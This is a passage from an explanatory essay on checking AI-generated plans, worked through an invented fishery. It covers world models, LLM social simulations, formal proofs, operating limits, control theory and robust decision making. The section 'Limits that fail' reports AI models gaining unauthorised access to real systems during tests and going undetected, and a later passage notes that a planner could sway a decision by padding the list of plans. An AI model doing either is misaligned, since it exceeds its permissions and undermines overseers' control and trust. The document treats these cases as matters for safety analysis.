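Any model of the fishery needs to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. A nondeterministic model specifies a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur or assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for every one of them.

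This avoids having to forecast what boat owners want or believe, but a set of behaviours wide enough to be safe may rule out every useful plan. Suppose the northern port in the invented fishery has 40 boats with quota, and the specification requires at least 20 of them to keep it for five years. If the model lets any owner sell at any time, it allows all 40 to sell in the first month. The verifier must reject quota trading because of that possibility, however unlikely it is.

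The modeller could narrow the set by assuming that no more than 10% of the remaining owners sell each year. About 24 boats would then still have quota after five years, and the plan would pass. At 15% a year, only about 18 would have it, and the plan would fail. The proof may be flawless in both cases, but its result depends on a guessed sales rate. The authority could try to enforce the assumption by refusing further transfers once 10% of owners have sold, but owners could still get round that limit by selling their companies.

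A very wide set can also make doing nothing look unacceptable, because it includes the possibility that boats ignore their quotas and wipe out the hake. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme she directs, Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Such a specification would suit a stock already in decline, but the reviewers would need a model of the fishery without the plan as well as one with it.

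### Extracting the planner's own model

If a capable planner already contains a world model, reviewers might be able to extract it instead of building one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. The paper describes the world as a set of states and a set of actions, with a probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

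An agent in this world receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and chooses its actions accordingly. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent are enough to work out every P with an error of at most

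√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose reviewers want to know the chance that hake increase after a cull. They give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: over the next 20 culls from the same starting state, hake increase at most k times, or they increase more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, and a competent agent tends to choose the more likely one. As reviewers raise k from a very low value, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". The value of k at which it switches, divided by 20, is an estimate of the chance.

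*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with 20 repetitions, a true chance of 0.35 and a δ of 0.2. The switch could give 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate would be between 0.25 and 0.35.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model still had a low average error. Longer training let the agent handle deeper goals, and the recovered model became more accurate. These results suggest that the method can work even when the agent fails at some goals, at least in a very small world.

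The fishery breaks several of the theorem's other assumptions:

- The probabilities must stay the same over time, but they will change when owners can trade quota.
- The set of states must be finite, and the reviewers' questions can only be about states that they are able to describe. They can't ask about a speculator they haven't thought of.
- The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A collapsed hake stock may never recover, so the theorem excludes the very loss that the reviewers most want to ask about.
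- The agent must see the full state of the world, whereas the authority sees landings and one survey a year.

Cifuentes removes the last assumption and also allows agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. But his result holds only if the goals concern the true state of the world. An agent whose goals concern what it observes can be a perfect agent without knowing the world behind its observations. For example, "more hake in the sea" is a goal about the world, while "a higher figure in the yearly survey" is a goal about an observation. A planner that has learned from survey figures may have only goals about observations.

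The reviewers would also have to know that the planner is competent. To check that it can reliably rebuild a hake stock, they would need to watch it try many times, either in real fisheries or in a model they trust, and they have neither. Richens and colleagues offer a way to avoid this requirement. If we assume only that the planner acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

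In STPA terms, the reviewers would then have the planner's process model. That would be useful, since they might discover that the planner treats landings as the whole catch. They would still have to compare the model with reality. They would also have to trust that the planner's answers to their questions match how it would really act, because the theorem assumes they do.

#### Why side effects may be missing

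A model good enough for reaching goals may still give poor estimates of how likely rare events are. If n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.11 for an event with an even chance. For an event with a 1% chance, it allows an error of about 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. To guarantee an estimate between 0.9% and 1.1%, the agent would need to be competent at goals with about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn such unlikely transitions. The sudden collapse of a fish stock could easily be such a transition.

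The choice of goals also matters. The theorem covers the whole world because the agent has to be competent at goals that involve every part of it. Suppose someone trains the fishery planner only to increase the hake population and the fleet's income. Seabirds that live on scraps from the boats affect neither, so the planner can meet its goals without modelling what the quota cut will do to them.

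A competent agent may also lack causal knowledge that a hazard analyst would want. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue goals perfectly without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other. The planner might know that boats leave a port in the same year that its ice plant closes, but not which leads to the other. That would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to subsidise the plant. According to earlier work they discuss, an agent does need causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment, as opposed to a new goal.

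### A world reduced to what the AI notices

Developers also want world models so that they can test an AI in a simulated environment before releasing it. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how simple such a simulation can be. They compare the AI to philosophy's "brain in a vat", which receives artificial signals and can't tell that the outside world is missing. The simulation needs only the actions the AI can take, the outcomes that reach it, and the statistical relation between the two.

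That is a sensible way to save effort when studying how an AI behaves, but people reviewing a plan need almost the opposite. If nobody reports the northern port's decline to the planner, such a simulation can leave out the port altogether. The developers could add the port's income to the list of outcomes, but only if they already suspect that the plan affects it.

Rosas and colleagues also find that no single model can be best for every purpose. The smallest models may use negative "probabilities" internally. They still give correct probabilities for what the AI observes, but nobody can interpret their internal states or generate a possible history from them. A reviewer therefore couldn't use such a model to see how a bad outcome came about.

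Someone investigating a bad outcome may want to run the model backwards to find the turning point. Rosas and colleagues prove that this reproduces the original process only under a strict condition. Once we know the state after a step and the action taken during it, knowing the actions at other steps must not change what we can infer about the state before it. A model of a hake collapse would probably not meet this condition. The stock might have collapsed because boats took too much, or because the cull let another fish multiply, and knowing the quotas and culls of many earlier years would help us judge which is more likely. We can still infer likely pasts from a model that can't run backwards, but those inferences may not be enough to reproduce how the system behaves.

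### Simulating a society with language models

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may contain some information about how boat owners and brokers would react. Researchers have begun to simulate societies by giving each artificial person a profile and asking a language model what that person would do. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more developed systems and compares some of its results with real data.

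One comparison, taken from an earlier study by Mou and colleagues, covers opinions on Twitter about the MeToo movement, the end of *Roe v. Wade* and Black Lives Matter. Each simulation included 1,000 people who had taken part. A language model simulated the 300 most influential users, and simple rules governed the attitudes of the other 700. The simulation ran for 14 steps, each representing twelve hours. The researchers adjusted the rules using one week of each movement and tested them on another.

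| Correlation with the real trend in attitudes | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version with rules only | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Language model plus "relative agreement" rule | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Language model plus "Lorenz" rule | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Adding the language model improved the correlation for all five rules tested, in all three movements. But a correlation of 0.76 accounts for a little over half of the variation in the real trend, and one of 0.61 for little more than a third. The best rule also differed between movements, so a reviewer could easily have picked the wrong one before the event. For *Roe v. Wade*, the combination that did best elsewhere did much worse than the best version without a language model.

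The simulated individuals may be less lifelike than they seem. They matched the stance of their real counterparts (support, oppose or neutral) in 90 to 97% of cases, but their F1 scores, which can reveal neglect of the rarer stances, were only 0.34 to 0.37. On MeToo, the simulation scored 0.34. If F1 here gives each stance equal weight, a program that always guessed the most common stance would score about 0.33, so the simulation may have done little more than follow the majority.

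Zhang and colleagues also simulated racial segregation in Chicago. They used 2010 census data for the city's 781 tracts and represented its 2.65 million residents with 19,235 weighted agents. They first moved 15% of the households at random, which lowered an index of separation between Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716. A language model then decided whether each type of household would stay or move. After 15 steps, the index had risen to 0.782, recovering a little over half of the loss. The Hispanic–White index recovered about 70% of its loss, and the Asian–White index returned almost exactly to its census value.

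This tests whether the simulation returns to a pattern whose main features the researchers had built in. Schools, transport and safety started at their real values, and the simulation had limits that prevented runaway sorting. The language model moved households in the right direction, which is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under an untried housing law. The Twitter comparison has a similar gap, because nobody made the simulated changes on the real platform.

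The language models may also have been trained on accounts of these events. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in some of their other studies by estimating economic indices for periods after the model's knowledge cutoff. But estimating the current value of an index is a different task from predicting the effect of a new policy.

Several critics doubt that better technology will be enough. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that language-model agents vary too little and tend to settle on the most probable response. In the invented fishery, a simulation full of typical owners would miss the one owner in two hundred who finds a new way round the rules, and that owner may be the most important person to include.

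*Too Human to Model* (2025) objects more generally that language-model agents are too detailed to serve as a simple theory of behaviour and too artificial to explain what real people do. The objection is based partly on an attempt to use such agents to rebuild the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread. If simulated skippers refuse to sell, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the quota rules or the wording of a prompt caused the refusal. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that these simulations need such audits before they can support scientific claims.

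These simulations could still help reviewers find reactions they had overlooked. An analyst can add a suggested reaction to the table of unsafe control actions and investigate it, even if the simulation forecasts poorly. Proving a plan safe requires much more, because the reactions the simulation leaves out matter too.

### What a proof leaves for people to check

A proof shows that something is true of a model, but someone still has to show that the model fits the world. Critics of formal verification make this point, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept it. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties of the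 hardware.

The argument for proofs is that they leave people with less to check. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more and larger proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people should audit those most carefully. This can mean much less work. She cites the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which has a proof of correctness. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

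Checking a proof's assumptions saves reviewers work only if the assumptions are easier to check than the plan they support. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, which favours checking moves against a model of the game. The fishery plan, by contrast, fits on one page, while the assumptions in any proof about it would have to describe the food web, the quota market and the courts.

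Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on such guarantees since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, at first under Dalrymple. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to the mathematical tools that such AI systems would use.

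Ammann's thesis, from May 2026, gives a further reason for the programme's turn to making society more resilient: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Neither reason shows that world models of economies or ecosystems are impossible.

The programme now begins with cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier and proofs have already worked. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems rely on. He added that information technology gives quick feedback, which matters if AI is about to change society. A firewall is also much easier to specify than a healthy fishery, and its designers decide what it contains.

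The programme's possible applications still include ecological and macroeconomic modelling, but with a more modest goal. Ammann wants to make such models more formal, easier to audit and more useful for important decisions, and says the aim there is not to certify AI systems to act on their own. She suggests that verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, because the evidence comes in many forms and the causes are uncertain.

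A consistency check would presumably look for contradictions within a model or between a model and the evidence. In the invented fishery, the stock model might assume that boats catch 10,000 tonnes of hake a year while the market model has them leasing quota for 14,000. An automatic check could find that contradiction before it misled anyone. But two food-web models could both pass even if the cull helps hake in one and harms them in the other, so the authority would still have to find out what the seals eat.

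## Can reviewers put limits on the plan instead of modelling the world?

Reviewers can restrict an action even when they can't predict its effects. They can set operating limits, which are stated bounds on what the plan may do, where, how fast and under which conditions. Similarly, a bank can cap daily spending on each card without knowing what its customers will buy. To enforce the cap, it only needs to know about cards, accounts and payments.

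In STPA, this means drawing a much narrower system boundary, which contains only the executor, its permissions, its budget and the people who supervise it. The market or ecosystem is outside the boundary, and the analyst has to allow for disturbances from it but not explain them. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to put inside the boundary whatever the designers have some control over, and the reviewers of the invented fishery plan have far more control over hunting permits than over seals.

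A narrow system boundary can hide other people's losses, as it did in the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues. But the fishery's reviewers can narrow the system without removing any losses from their list, because a hazard inside the boundary can harm people outside it.

### The fishery plan with limits

The reviewers could send the invented plan back and ask for a version with these limits, whose numbers are also invented:

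- Hunters may kill at most 100 seals a year for three years, in one named bay and outside the pupping season.
- Boats may lease quota to one another for the current season only, up to 5% of the total catch. Nobody may sell quota.
- The authority may cut the total catch by a third, and needs fresh approval to change it again.
- The plan may spend 2 million over three years, from an account that holds nothing else.
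- A named officer, who answers to the minister and not to the authority, can halt the cull and the leasing.

The cull now has only six kinds of controller: the minister, the officer, the authority, the software that issues permits, the hunters, and the inspectors who count carcasses. Quota speculators matter less than before, because a lease that ends with the season gives them little time to wait for the price to rise.

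One hazard is that hunters have killed more seals than the plan allows. The software could cause this through an unsafe control action, issuing a permit when there is no room left under the limit. This could happen if the software counts only reported carcasses. Suppose hunters have reported 85, and three of them hold unused permits for 10 seals each. The software compares 85 with the limit of 100 and issues a fourth permit for 10, so the total could reach 125.

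The remedy is to count a permit against the limit as soon as the software issues it. Let k be the number of seals killed and p the number that hunters may still kill under their current permits. The software issues a permit for 10 seals only if k + p + 10 is at most 100. When a hunter kills a seal, k rises by one and p falls by one, and when a permit expires, p falls. These rules keep k + p from exceeding 100, so k can't exceed 100 either. Reviewers can therefore prove that the cull stays within its limit without modelling hake.

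Another unsafe control action is letting the cull continue while hunters are shooting outside the bay. The officer might do this because the hunters' own logbooks are the only source for their positions. Trackers on the boats would let the officer see where they are.

A correct command can also fail to take effect. The officer may order a halt while some hunters are at sea without a radio. If each permit lapses every evening unless the officer renews it, the hunting stops even when no message gets through.

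With these changes, the reviewers can certify that hunters working under the plan will kill no more than 100 seals a year, provided certain assumptions hold. They can't certify that the hake will recover, or even that the cull won't harm them. If the northern port holds 4% of the quota, it would also need its own leasing limit, because all of that share could be leased elsewhere in one season without breaking the 5% limit.

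### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that a component keeps its guarantee as long as an assumption about the rest of the system holds. One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption, so they can check a large system one piece at a time. The permit software assumes that no hunter kills more seals than a permit covers, and inspectors who check every returning boat can guarantee that. Reviewers need to watch for circular assumptions, though. If inspectors check only the boats that the software flags, and the software flags only boats that inspectors have reported, neither will find anything.

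If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, though harm doesn't necessarily follow. Each assumption therefore needs a monitor and someone who acts on what it detects. *ACCESS* (2024), which presents a method for building safety arguments, says that some of this work has to move from development to when the system is running.

| Assumption in the invented plan | Monitor | Response if it fails |
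|---|---|---|
| At most one killed seal in five sinks before anyone counts it | Observers on some boats compare hits with carcasses | Lower the limit on carcasses |
| Nobody hunts seals in the bay without a permit | Patrols, and checks of dead seals on beaches | Count the extra deaths against the limit |
| At least 15,000 seals live on the coast | A count from the air before each season | Issue no permits that year |
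| Every lease appears in the register | An audit of landings against the register | Allow no new leases |

In the row about sinking seals, the right limit depends on the assumed share of killed seals that sink. If one in five sinks, 100 recovered carcasses mean 125 dead seals, so the authority should set the limit at 80 carcasses to keep deaths to 100. But if one in three sinks, a limit of 80 carcasses would allow 120 deaths.

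Some assumptions can prove false without early warning. For example, the plan assumes that a lease creates no lasting right to fish, and the authority might find out that this is wrong only when a judge rules on it.

### What automated driving adds

Makers of automated cars also have to say where their guarantees stop. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, such as motorways in daylight and light rain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2022) extends the idea to other autonomous systems, including ships, drones and robots. It requires developers to state their assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will operate, and to argue separately that it stays safe inside and outside that domain.

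The description has to be detailed enough to separate cases that matter for safety. An office robot's domain may include "walls", but some sensors can't detect a see-through wall. A shuttle bus needs separate entries for children and adults. In the invented fishery, "seals" may be too coarse. If a rare species shares the bay with a common one, hunters could kill every rare seal and still stay under the limit of 100.

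A system also has to notice when it leaves its domain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow. No system can recognise the boundary of its domain perfectly, so they recommend margins and, where necessary, indirect measurements. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. The fishery authority could likewise add a margin to its seal limit. If the count can be up to a quarter too high, a count of 18,750 may mean only 15,000 seals, so the authority should stop issuing permits below 18,750.

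The system needs what the guidance calls a minimum risk strategy for when it is outside its domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car caught in extreme weather can't change the weather. Stopping at once is not always safest. If the fishery officer cancels all leases in the middle of a season, boats that have already caught hake under those leases may dump the fish. It would probably be better to let current leases run out and allow no new ones.

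Handing control to a person is a common strategy, and Hawkins and colleagues list several ways it can fail. In one driver study they cite, people took around 35 seconds to steady an automated car's steering after taking over. People are also poor at watching a system that rarely needs them, and they lose skills they seldom use. An officer who has not had to halt anything for two years would have the same trouble, so the authority should hold drills.

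The comparison with driving has limits. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for domains that are complex but known. Even for driving, Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, and that an analysis of conditions outside the domain covers only what people can imagine. A single car changes the road very little, whereas quota leasing could change which boats exist, and with them the domain for which reviewers approved it.

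Hawkins told the University of York that the environment and the interactions within it must be part of the assurance. SACE therefore does not endorse treating the sea as only a source of disturbance. This simplification is acceptable for a guarantee about the number of seals killed, which few events in the sea can affect, but not for a guarantee about hake.

### How far control can go without prediction

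The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made this difference precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety sets a limit on what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then turn at most one disturbance into a particular outcome, so a controller with three responses can bring at most three disturbances to that outcome. If nine disturbances are possible, at least three different outcomes will remain, however well the controller chooses. In general:

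number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The officer in the invented fishery can only halt the plan or let it continue. Water temperature, disease and foreign boats all change the hake stock, so the officer can't hold it steady. But none of these can increase the number of seals that hunters kill under permit. Ashby's law still applies to reviewers who set operating limits, so they choose to control something that few disturbances can affect.

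A later theorem seems to rule out control without a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that produces events S with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with events R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy:

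H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, so it always gives the same response to the same event. Suppose a regulator sometimes gave two responses to one event, and these led to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not be optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses for an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses just one of them.

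In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping. The permit software has a model in this sense because it maps "room under the limit" to "issue" and "no room" to "refuse". It has no information about what seals eat and makes no predictions. Whoever designs the mapping must know, or find out by trial, which responses lead to which outcomes, but doesn't have to build that knowledge into the controller. In this case, the knowledge is about permits and carcasses.

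The theorem has other limits. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are more complex than necessary. They also assume that the probabilities of S stay constant or change slowly. That assumption would fail if a plan reorganised a market. And predictable outcomes need not be good. If a sea has no hake, every survey gives the same result, so the entropy is zero.

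People often take Conant and Ashby's theorem to mean that every successful controller must contain a model that predicts the world. Conant and Ashby encouraged this reading with their title and by calling model-making compulsory. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises computational theories of mind but accepts that regulation requires an internal model, though it counts a thermostat as having one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

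Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 paper doesn't prove the claim in its title. They call a controller a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the controller and its environment never leave once inside it. The permit rule meets this definition because k + p never rises above 100. By their own, different theorem, an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

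These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without changing its own state, so an observer can only attribute to it a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that designers must always start by building a model.

More demanding kinds of control do require more modelling. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the 1970 theorem with the internal model principle from control engineering. Under that principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To hold the hake stock exactly level through a natural cycle in water temperature, the authority's rule would need that cycle built into it.

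The authority could instead correct errors after they appear, for example by cutting the catch whenever a survey shows fewer hake. It would then need to know only that less fishing leaves more hake. Conant and Ashby regard this as an inferior kind of control, because the error has to happen before the controller can respond. A cow's brain, for example, can raise heat production after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin usually detect cold air before the blood cools. Correcting errors works well when they appear early and people can undo them. It suits hake poorly, because the authority surveys the stock only once a year and the stock may never recover from a collapse.

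### Small actions with large effects

Someone still has to choose the limit. Limiting the plan to killing 100 seals protects the hake only if killing that many can't harm the hake much, and the permit records contain no evidence about that.

In some systems, a smaller action reliably has a smaller effect. In the invented three-species food web, hake change by s − pq for each unit of seals that hunters remove. If s, p and q are all between 0 and 1, hake fall or rise by at most one unit for each unit of seals removed. A cull one-tenth the size can therefore do at most one-tenth of the worst possible harm, even if nobody knows whether it helps or hurts. The possible benefit shrinks too, so a cull small enough to be harmless may be too small to help.

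This proportion holds for small disturbances to a stable community. It can fail near a threshold, such as a stock size below which hake can't recover. It often fails in institutions, where a single lease could lead to a lawsuit in which a judge rules that all quota is property.

Reviewers should also state limits in amounts that the plan itself can't increase. The selling program in the flash crash of 2010 was limited to a fixed share of trading volume, but its own sales added to that volume.

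Reviewers can also ask whether any effect of a permitted action would still be large if the action were small. Likely examples include a legal precedent, a disease, the loss of a last breeding colony, and a price that others copy. A clause stating that leases create no property right would reduce the danger from the lawsuit. Reviewers need knowledge of the world to find these effects and can miss some, so operating limits reduce the need for that knowledge but don't remove it.

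### Limited plans that add up

Reviewers can find that each plan respects its limits even when the combined effect is larger than any one limit allows. If ten coastal districts each approved a cull of 100 seals, hunters could kill 1,000. If each of ten plans may reduce the hake stock by 2%, together they could reduce it by about 18%. Effects can also add up over time, as when a minister renews a three-year cull three times and it lasts twelve years.

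One remedy is a common budget. A single body sets a total for the whole coast, and every plan, including a renewal, has to draw on it. This also stops a planner from getting round a limit by splitting one large plan into several small ones. However, the body needs authority over all the plans, and no single body has that authority if some of them belong to a neighbouring state.

A budget also works only for quantities that people can add, such as seals, tonnes of fish or money. It does not cover interactions between agents that different reviewers approved separately, such as pricing agents that learn to keep prices high. SACE offers little help with these interactions because Hawkins and colleagues leave out the risks that arise when several autonomous systems work together.

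### Limits that fail

An AI executor may also get past its limits. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models it was testing internally had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. These incidents show that confinement can fail, but not how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the developers had weakened or removed some safeguards for the tests.

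Monitoring failed too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, its earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment this severe.

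The reviewers can respond by keeping enforcement outside the executor's control. In the invented fishery, the officer could sign every permit on paper, a bank could hold the plan's money, and another ministry could employ the inspectors. Faulty or manipulated software could then print any number of permits, but hunters could not legally use them without the officer's signature. This protection is slower than an automatic check and would not suit an executor that trades thousands of times a second.

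People can also weaken limits through a series of reasonable exceptions. A minister might raise the limit on the number of seals culled because the cull seems to be working. The approval can require any increase to go back to the reviewers, who should remember from the invented food web that a few good surveys can come before a decline.

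## Can reviewers test a plan against many imperfect models?

Setting a safe limit on the invented seal cull requires some knowledge of how hake respond to it, and ecologists may offer several models that disagree. Reviewers can run the plan through all the models to find the conditions under which it fails. They don't have to decide which model is right or predict what will happen if the minister approves the plan.

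A model that forecasts poorly can still help with the second question, because reviewers can learn from it which unknown, such as the seals' diet, determines whether the cull works.

This approach grew partly out of an argument about computer models of war at RAND, an American research organisation. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers had two months and knew which forces each side had, but they declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes later developed robust decision making, a method for getting such insight, and set it out in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. A plan is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

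### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. In the fishery they would be:

1. The reviewers agree on their aims, list several plans, and list the assumptions they are unsure about.
2. An analyst runs every plan through the models many times, changing the assumptions each time, much as an ensemble ecosystem model does.
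3. A computer searches the results for the combinations of assumptions that best separate failures from successes.
4. The reviewers compare how the plans do under those combinations. They then choose a plan, or revise one and start again.

The invented three-species food web illustrates the third step. A cull changes the hake population by s − pq, where s is the direct gain and pq is the loss through the other fish. When s, p and q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cull harms hake in a quarter of runs. The search then looks for a short description of those runs.

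| Runs | Share in which the cull harms hake | Share of all harmful runs included |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 100% |
| s below 0.3 and q above 0.5 | 79% | 48% |
| The same, with p also above 0.5 | 99.9% | 30% |

Analysts call the first share "density" and the second "coverage". Adding a condition usually raises density and lowers coverage, so someone has to decide how many failures the description may leave out. As with the ensemble, these shares are not probabilities.

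The reviewers could still use the second row to revise the plan so that hunting starts only if a diet study rules out the combination of seals eating few hake and a lot of the other fish. If the study is accurate, the cull then harms hake in 13% of all runs instead of 25%. The analyst can run the revised plan again and look for what the remaining failures have in common.

### Three plans and three models

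Suppose the reviewers use each of three models to score three versions of the plan from 0 to 100. The score combines the hake stock after ten years with the income of the fishing towns. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Seals eat mainly hake | Seals hold down a fish that eats hake | Warmer water causes the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cull | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Quota cut only | 70 | 65 | 55 |
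| Small cull with quota cut | 85 | 50 | 45 |

Reviewers can compare plans by regret. A plan's regret under a model is the best score any plan gets under that model minus this plan's score. If warmer water is the cause, the best score is 55, so the full cull has a regret of 15. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest. Reviewers could instead give each model a weight and pick the plan with the highest weighted average score.

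| Plan | Largest regret | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cull | 45 | 53.3 | **86** |
| Quota cut only | 30 | **63.3** | 68 |
| Small cull with quota cut | **15** | 60 | 77.5 |

Each rule picks a different plan from the same scores. Someone who weights the first model at 0.8 is saying that seals probably eat mainly hake. Minimax regret leaves out how likely each model is, so a far-fetched model can decide the result.

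Equal weights depend on how the reviewers count models, so they are not necessarily neutral. If two ecologists each submit a version of the first model with the same scores, the view that seals eat mainly hake gets half the total weight. The small cull with a quota cut then wins by 66.25 to 65, although the reviewers have no new evidence about seals.

Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because the winner depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the AI planner adds a fourth plan, to fish the other species heavily, which scores 40, 90 and 50. This plan has a largest regret of 60, so it can't win. But it raises the best score under the second model from 65 to 90, which increases the largest regret of the small cull from 15 to 40. The quota cut's largest regret stays at 30, so it becomes the winner. A planner that writes the list of plans can therefore influence the choice without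 changing any model. Reviewers should add and remove plans themselves to see whether the winner changes.

Reviewers can also work out what someone would have to believe for each plan to score best. Suppose the second and third models share the remaining weight equally. The quota cut then has the highest average if the first model's weight is below about 45%, the full cull if it is above about 54%, and the small cull if it is in between. Anyone who prefers the full cull on these scores must therefore think it more likely than not that seals eat mainly hake, and an ecologist can question that belief.

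None of these rules determines how much weight the score should give to hake relative to income, or to one port's income relative to another's. If the reviewers disagree about those weights, they would do better to keep separate scores.

### Testing a rule on simulated fisheries

Fisheries scientists have their own version of this approach, called management strategy evaluation. They test new management strategies on simulated fish populations because large-scale experiments on real ones are almost impossible, as De Oliveira, Kell and colleagues explain in *Managing without best predictions*.

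The test covers the whole routine by which an authority manages a fish stock. A computer simulates the stock and a survey of it, including the survey's errors. A harvest rule turns the survey result into a catch limit, simulated boats catch that amount, and the computer works out next year's stock. After many simulated years, the scientists look at how much fish is left and how much the boats have caught. The rule uses only the survey result, not the true size of the stock, which a real authority wouldn't know either.

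A small invented example starts with 50,000 tonnes of hake and runs for ten years. The first rule always allows a catch of 8,000 tonnes. The other two each allow a fixed share of the survey's estimate of the stock. The stock grows by a constant percentage each year before fishing, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Simulated fishery | Stock after ten years if boats take 8,000 tonnes a year | If they take 15% of the survey figure | If they take 10% of the survey figure |
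|---|---|---|---|
| 20% growth, accurate survey | 102,000 | 81,000 | 130,000 |
| 10% growth, accurate survey | 2,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 20% growth, survey 50% too high | 102,000 | 39,000 | 81,000 |
| 10% growth, survey 50% too high | 2,000 | 13,000 | 30,000 |

Suppose the reviewers require at least 25,000 tonnes of fish to remain at the end. The fixed catch fails whenever growth is slow. The 15% rule passes with either slow growth or a bad survey, but not both. The 10% rule passes every test but allows a smaller catch. With an accurate survey, boats would land 5,000 tonnes in the first year instead of 7,500.

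The fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth explains that the traditional alternative is to base the catch limit on the best assessment of the stock. If the best assessment here assumed 20% growth and an accurate survey, the fixed catch of 8,000 tonnes would look safe.

The result depends on which simulated fisheries the scientists include. In *Management strategy evaluation*, Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014) say that ranking these simulations by plausibility is one of the main challenges. If the reviewers consider the last row of the table too unlikely to matter, the 15% rule passes and the fleet catches more at first. Deciding whether that row matters is the same kind of judgement as choosing weights for the three models.

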